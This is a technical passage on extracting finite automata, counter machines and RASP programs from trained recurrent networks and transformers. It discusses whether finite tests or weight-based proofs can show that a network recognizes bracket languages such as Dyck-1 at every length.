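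The third network did far better, but the bracket experiment did not include an LSTM with peepholes alone. Wang and colleagues did test one on palindromes of up to 100 symbols, where error rates were 28.4% with peepholes alone, 28.0% with state regularization alone and 10.5% with both. The benefit also depended on the amount of data. When trained on about 1,000 strings instead of 22,000, the third network got 38% of the deepest bracket strings wrong.

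Wang and colleagues plotted the values inside two of the networks as each read a bracket string. In the ordinary LSTM, both the hidden state and the memory cell drifted. In the regularized LSTM with peepholes, the hidden state switched between two values, one for accept and one for reject, while a memory cell with saturated gates tracked the bracket depth. This looks like a two-state counter machine, but that is an interpretation of the plot, since their extraction algorithm recovers only finite automata.

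### Programs from transformers

A transformer has no running state to cluster, so researchers have extracted programs from it instead. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first rewriting the whole transformer as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with the number of layers.

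The second stage makes it readable by removing each part that barely affects the output and replacing learned matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to earlier copies of this symbol". Huang and colleagues accept the result as faithful if it matches the transformer's predictions at every scored position in at least 90% of test inputs.

They applied this method to small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. They often recovered short programs from the transformers that generalized to longer strings. The program for Majority compares how often each symbol has occurred, and programs for bounded-depth Dyck languages count brackets. The method failed on transformers that did not generalize, which suggests that these transformers had not learned a short program.

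That failure could also have another cause. The rewriting assumes that a simpler linear operation can replace layer normalization with almost no effect on the output. Huang and colleagues found that this assumption tends to hold for transformers that generalize. Where it does not hold, the extraction could fail even if the transformer follows a simple procedure.

The 90% standard also allows drift, because a program can meet it and still differ from the transformer on one input in ten. Rounding matters here too, because the extracted programs compute with real numbers, while C-RASP programs compute with exact counts. Huang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of program express the same functions if the real-valued programs round their intermediate results, use no position information and restrict their weights to certain values.

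### Three machines for one drifting counter

The earlier example of a network that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b shows how much the choice of machine matters. The network accepts if the result is less than 0.5 from zero. Suppose it also checks that all the a's come first. Three machines could describe it:

- A finite automaton accepts a^n b^n up to n = 20 and nothing else. L* might produce it before running out of time.
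- An exact counter machine adds and subtracts 1 and accepts at zero. This is the machine that rounding would give.
- An unequal-step machine adds 0.99 and subtracts 0.98, as the network does.

They agree on short strings and then diverge:

| String | Network | Finite automaton | Exact counter | Unequal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^20 b^20 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| a^40 b^40 | accept | reject | accept | accept |
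| a^100 b^100 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| a^100 b^101 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| a^4900 b^4950 | accept | reject | reject | accept |

The exact counter describes the intended language. The unequal-step machine describes the network, including its approximate method of comparing the two totals. The finite automaton describes only the network's behavior on the shortest strings.

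A fidelity score can still rank the finite automaton above the exact counter, depending on the test strings:

| Test | Finite automaton | Exact counter | Unequal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network on a^n b^n, n from 1 to 1,000 | 97.1% | 4.9% | 100% |
| Agreement with the language on the same strings | 2.0% | 100% | 4.9% |
| Agreement with the network on the 1,010 strings it accepts with 1 to 1,000 a's | 2.0% | 4.9% | 100% |

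The finite automaton scores 97.1% in the first row because both it and the network reject nearly all the long strings, though for different reasons. If the test includes every combination of 1 to 1,000 a's followed by 1 to 1,000 b's, a machine that rejects everything agrees with the network on 99.9% of strings, while the exact counter agrees with it on 99.8%. A high fidelity score therefore means little unless the test contains many strings that the network accepts and many near misses.

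The unequal-step machine is a counter machine. Multiplying all its values by 100 makes them whole numbers, so that it adds 99 for each a, subtracts 98 for each b, and accepts any result from −49 to 49. Merrill's proof that threshold tests add no power to counter machines covers this case. The network's language is therefore a real-time counter language, but not the intended one, because for large n the network accepts only strings with about 99 b's for every 98 a's.

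Few real networks are this simple. If the forget gate is slightly below 1, each step also removes a fraction of the stored value, which no fixed pair of steps can reproduce. In the stack network that Sun and colleagues trained on palindromes, the step size changed within a single string. On ababcbaba, the four pops removed 0.998, 0.821, 0.867 and 0.276 of a symbol, when each should have removed a whole one.

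Even when the steps are steady, building a faithful machine requires measuring them precisely. If the measured difference between the steps is off by 0.001, the predicted final value is off by 0.5 after 500 pairs, which is enough to change the answer. Predictions up to n = 10,000 require measuring the difference to within about 0.00005.

### Did the network learn the exact counter?

There is a good case that the drifting network in the example learned to count, if the question is about its method. It adds for every a and subtracts for every b at any length, rather than keeping a separate state for each count up to 49, as a finite automaton would. The exact counter captures this method. It also predicts that a small repair, making the amounts the network adds and subtracts equal, would let it count correctly as far as its number format allowed.

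Sun and colleagues made a similar repair by rounding their stack network. The rounded network classified long bracket strings correctly without further training, so most of the right procedure must already have been in its weights. Chomsky drew a comparable distinction for people between knowledge of a language and performance in using it, so someone who loses track of a deeply nested sentence may still know the rule.

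One objection is that training produced the unequal steps too. When El-Naggar and colleagues started ReLU networks at the exact weights, training moved them away, so the error in those networks was more than the distance left to a target that training had nearly reached. The same network also makes the same mistake on the same string every time, unlike a tired or distracted speaker.

The repair also relies on knowing the intended language, which the steps alone do not show. Steps of 0.99 and 0.98 are slightly wrong for a^n b^n but exactly right for a language with 99 b's for every 98 a's. Rounding the steps to the nearest whole number does not solve this problem. One of the LSTMs that Fun and colleagues trained counted correctly past n = 100,000 with steps of about 0.4, which would round to zero.

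An exact counter is an even worse description of a GRU. The GRU's steps usually shrink as the count grows, so making one pair of steps equal would not turn it into an exact counter.

For an LSTM with steady but unequal steps, the most defensible claim is that it learned to count approximately. The exact counter explains how the network works, but only a machine with the measured steps predicts which long strings the network accepts. Yellin and Weiss give verifying a network's correctness as one reason to extract its grammar, but a network can reject a^100 b^100 even if the grammar extracted from it is a perfect grammar for a^n b^n.

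## Can a finite test show that a network is right at every length?

A finite automaton that tracks bracket depth only up to 50 is right about every string of up to 100 symbols, because a balanced string of that length cannot nest any deeper. It has 52 states, one for each depth from 0 to 50 and one for rejection. Its first mistake comes at 102 symbols, where it rejects 51 opening brackets followed by 51 closing ones. It correctly classifies the other 5 × 10^30 or so strings of that length, so a random test would almost certainly miss the error.

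A finite test can prove that a network is right at every length only if something else limits how complicated the network's behaviour can be. Such a limit gives a definite test length for small finite automata, but the length required for networks that count is usually enormous or impossible to compute, so a proof has to be based on the weights.

### Comparing two finite automata

Two automata with m and n states that agree on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols agree on all strings. *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) calls this bound optimal and derives it from the usual algorithm for minimizing automata. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives a short proof along these lines:

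1. Pool the states of both automata and divide them into two groups, accepting and non-accepting.
2. Split a group if reading some symbol takes its states into different groups. After i rounds, two states share a group exactly when no string of up to i symbols leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection.
3. If a round splits nothing, later rounds won't either, since each round depends only on the groups that the previous one left.
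4. The pool starts with two groups and can form at most m + n, so the splitting ends after at most m + n − 2 rounds.

If the two starting states still share a group at the end, the automata agree on strings of every length.

Bracket languages come close to this bound. The automata for depth limits of 50 and 51 have 52 and 53 states, which gives a bound of 103, and the shortest string on which they disagree has 102 symbols.

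Running both automata on every string up to the bound is impractical. There are about 2 × 10^31 strings of up to 103 brackets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 640 trillion years. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) rejects trying every string for the same reason and uses the splitting procedure instead, which here has to handle only 105 states. But the procedure needs a list of states and transitions, which a trained network does not come with.

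A network's number format limits how many states it can have, but the limit is far too high to be useful for testing. An LSTM with ten units carries 20 numbers from one symbol to the next. In 32-bit arithmetic, these can form up to 2^640 combinations, or about 5 × 10^192, so a test based on this limit would need strings longer than any computer could process. The network may reach only a tiny fraction of these states, but a test cannot establish that.

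For Dyck-1 with no depth limit, the bound does not apply, since no finite automaton recognizes the language. A recurrent network with a fixed amount of memory must eventually fail on it, so any claim that such a network is right at every length assumes ideal arithmetic.

### When a sufficient test length exists

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training strings must be for an ideal learner to generalize to every length. The learner sees the right answer for every string up to some length and picks the simplest description that fits. If the true language has an automaton with at most c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough.

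They prove that a computable limit exists for a class of descriptions exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two of them define the same language. Given such a limit, the algorithm can run both descriptions on every string up to that length and compare the results. Conversely, if an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same language, it can find every pair that differs among the finitely many descriptions of a given size. It can then search for the shortest string that separates each pair, and the length of the longest of these strings is the limit.

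No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars generate the same language, so there is no computable string length up to which testing would always settle the question. This affects grammars like those that Yellin and Weiss extracted from LSTMs, although a person may be able to prove that two particular grammars are equivalent.

The learner must also know the maximum size in advance. Without it, a test on all strings of up to 100 brackets can't rule out the depth-50 automaton, and extending the test to 102 brackets still can't rule out the depth-51 automaton. Chen and colleagues show that without this information, no learner can be sure when it has seen enough, even if the language is finite.

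They also found limits for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. For one-layer programs, which include Majority, the limit grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. The restricted two-layer programs all accept every string made up only of 1s, so none of them recognizes a bracket language, whichever bracket the 1 stands for.

### Why C-RASP has no computable limit

Yang and colleagues prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that full C-RASP has no computable length generalization bound, even with only two layers. Their proof turns equations into C-RASP programs.

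A C-RASP program can encode the equation x · y = z by accepting exactly the strings of the form x^n (z^n y Z^n Y)^m, where Y and Z are second copies of the letters y and z. For n = 2 and m = 3, the string is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY. It has two x's, three y's and six z's, so the letter counts solve the equation. Apart from checking the order of the letters, the program only compares counts. At each y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at each Y the z's and Z's so far must be equal in number.

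Larger equations break down into additions and multiplications like this one. A larger program can check each operation in its own section of the string and require every variable to have the same count in all sections. The program accepts some string exactly when the original equation has a whole-number solution.

Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. If a sufficient test length could be computed from a program's size, an algorithm could decide this by running the equation's corresponding program on every string up to that length. The required length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of the program's size.

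This is a worst case over all programs of a given size. Two particular programs, such as a correct Dyck-1 program and a faulty copy of it, may differ on very short strings.

### Transformers with limited precision

The same impossibility holds for transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because they recognize the same languages as C-RASP. If they also round inside attention, a computable limit exists, but Yang and colleagues prove that it grows exponentially with network size.

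Testing some networks does require strings that long. A one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can accept strings with at least 2^p a's and reject all others. With p = 20, it accepts nothing shorter than 1,048,576 symbols, so on shorter strings it behaves exactly like a network that rejects everything.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives explicit formulas for a sufficient test length, C, for fully rounded transformers without positional encodings. If a learned network and a target network agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings. C is the smaller of two numbers. The first grows exponentially with the width of each attention head. The second, for a two-symbol alphabet, is (rL + 1)(rL + 2)/2, where L is the number of layers in the learned network and r depends on the number format. If rL were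 1,000, the second number would be about 500,000 symbols.

The proof builds an automaton that reads a string and tracks whether the two networks have disagreed yet. In these transformers, later symbols cannot remove information that attention has already stored, so the automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. If it can reach a disagreement, it can do so without visiting any state twice, and such a path has length at most C.

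Henry and colleagues also consider testing on random strings instead of all strings. If the networks disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a sufficient length, they disagree on less than 3ε of longer random strings. This would be a weak guarantee for brackets, because almost all long random strings are unbalanced and a network that rejected everything would rarely be wrong.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reduces the number of test strings. It stores a repeated piece once, with a repeat count, so a million a's followed by a b takes only a few dozen bits. If two one-layer C-RASP programs differ, they differ on some string whose compressed form is at most polynomial in the programs' size. The same is true of two programs that count only up to fixed thresholds. The number of strings to check therefore falls from doubly exponential to exponential in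 program size, though the strings can still be exponentially long.

The table compares the main classes, each with a limit on the size of the model:

| Class of models | Sufficient test length | Counting or bracket languages in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with up to c states | 2c − 2 | Bounded-depth Dyck |
| Context-free grammars | No computable limit | a^n b^n, Dyck-k |
| One-layer C-RASP, in the form studied by Chen and colleagues | Grows with the square of the largest constant | Majority |
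| C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable limit | a^n b^n c^n, Dyck-1, bounded-depth Dyck |
| Transformers with two or more layers that do not round inside attention | No computable limit | The same |
| Transformers that round everything and have no positional encoding | Exponential in the size of the network | Counts up to a fixed threshold |

The fully rounded transformers cannot recognize even the simplest bracket language, Dyck-1 with a depth limit of one, whose strings are side-by-side pairs such as `()()()`. An automaton for this language has to return to its starting state after every pair, which the automata for these transformers cannot do. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* lists the language, written as `(ab)*`, among those that its bounds do not cover. The theorems with a computable test length therefore do not help with transformers on bracket languages.

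### A proof from the weights

A proof based on the weights can cover strings of any length, because a few calculations may be enough for all of them. Lan and colleagues wrote such a proof for the network with a single counting unit that their MDL search evolved for a^n b^n. Its three output units give values for a, b and the end of the string. The network replaces negative values with zero and divides the rest by their sum to get probabilities.

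Every position in a correct string falls into one of four cases:

| Symbol just read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| The k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| The k-th b, with k less than n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| The n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

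The output for b is 1 if the counter is positive and 0 if it is zero, however large the count is, so the table holds for n = 5 and for n = 5 million. After the last b, only the tiny output for the end remains, and dividing it by itself gives a probability of 1. Elsewhere, the same tiny value makes the probabilities wrong by at most about 3 in 10 million.

The table also covers incorrect strings, because the first illegal symbol always follows a legal beginning. One of the four rows therefore applies, and the network gives that symbol a probability close to zero.

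Lan and colleagues give a similar proof for Dyck-1. When o brackets are open, the evolved network's hidden unit has the value 1 − o. The output for a closing bracket is zero when o is zero, and the output for the end of the string is zero or negative when o is positive. The network therefore always assigns zero probability to an illegal closing bracket or an early end.

This theorem concerns only which symbols are legal. In the language used for training, the next symbol is an opening bracket with probability 0.3 at every depth. The probability the network assigns to an opening bracket falls as the depth increases and is about 0.03 with 50 brackets open. The network therefore recognizes Dyck-1 correctly but does not accurately model how often deep strings occur.

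Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, although whole-number counters stay exact up to the limit of the number format. The proofs are short because the networks are tiny and their weights are simple fractions. An ordinary LSTM has many more weights, and its gates get close to 1 without reaching it, so the corresponding table would need an error bound in every row.

### A verified bracket-matching transformer

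Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, verify a hand-built two-layer transformer for Dyck-1. The design comes from *The Transformer Cookbook* and, like the one that Bhattamishra and colleagues proved correct, averages bracket values of 1 and −1. On the unbalanced string `())(` it computes these numbers:

| Symbol read | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value so far | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
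| Error: size of a negative average | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average error so far | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

At the last position, the transformer outputs the average value and the average error, which are 0 and 1/12 here. The average value is zero exactly when the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the average error is zero exactly when closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. Both are zero exactly when the string is in Dyck-1, whatever its length.

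Wang and colleagues then describe the transformer in an algebra of actions, as a process that receives a string, performs a sequence of internal steps and emits the two numbers. The algebra's rules let them relabel each internal step as silent and then remove it. In the resulting equation, the transformer receives a string, emits the two numbers and waits for the next string.

The algebra adds little to the evidence about brackets. It checks how the parts fit together but relies on the earlier arithmetic for the value of the emitted pair, so the same derivation would work for a design that computed the wrong numbers. The final test for zero also takes place outside the transformer and assumes exact arithmetic. On long strings, a violation may leave only a very small number to detect.

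They verify a second transformer, for brackets nested at most two deep, that does not rely on a tiny final number. Like one of the designs by Yao and colleagues, it matches brackets from the inside out, one level per layer. Each position starts with a marker of 1, which changes to 0 when its bracket is matched. On `((()))`, the outermost pair keeps its markers, so the network rejects the string. Long strings are instead difficult for the attention step, which has to pick out the nearest unmatched bracket using position values that differ by only 1/n between neighbours.

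### From an extracted machine to the network

An extracted machine is often easier to verify than the network it came from. For a finite automaton, the splitting procedure can settle whether the automaton recognizes the intended regular language. For C-RASP programs, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses the model checker Kind 2 to search for a proof that two programs agree at every length, or for a string on which they differ.

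No method can succeed on every pair of programs, but this one works on several familiar languages. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues started with a correct program and searched for a smaller equivalent. Whenever the checker found a string on which the two programs differed, they added it to the examples that guided the search. For Dyck-1, the process took 21 rounds and about 42 seconds of checking. It did not finish within the five-minute limit when depth was capped at 3 or 12.

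The checker matters because a program can look almost right in tests. When Jiang and colleagues searched for a Dyck-1 program using only labelled strings of up to 100 symbols, the program they found scored 99.5% on held-out strings. That score does not show which longer strings the program gets wrong.

These proofs are about the programs, which the search did not derive from trained transformers. A proof about a machine extracted from a network applies to the network only if the machine matches the network's output on every input of every length, and showing this again requires an argument from the weights.

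For networks with a fixed set of states, this argument can be simple. Suppose a unit stores a yes/no fact and updates it by the rule h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}). Any value between 0.9 and 1 produces a new value between about 0.947 and 0.964, so the value stays between 0.9 and 1 at every later step, even with small rounding errors, and the fact is never lost. A similar proof for the four clusters that Delétang and colleagues found in their Parity network would have to show that each symbol moves every point in a cluster's region into the region of the correct next cluster.

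A counter's values do not stay inside a fixed set of small regions, so the proof has to show that its steps cancel exactly. If the steps do not cancel exactly, the weights can still support a more limited guarantee. For example, if each matched pair adds an error of at most 0.001 and the network accepts totals less than 0.5 from zero, it accepts a^n b^n for every n below 500.
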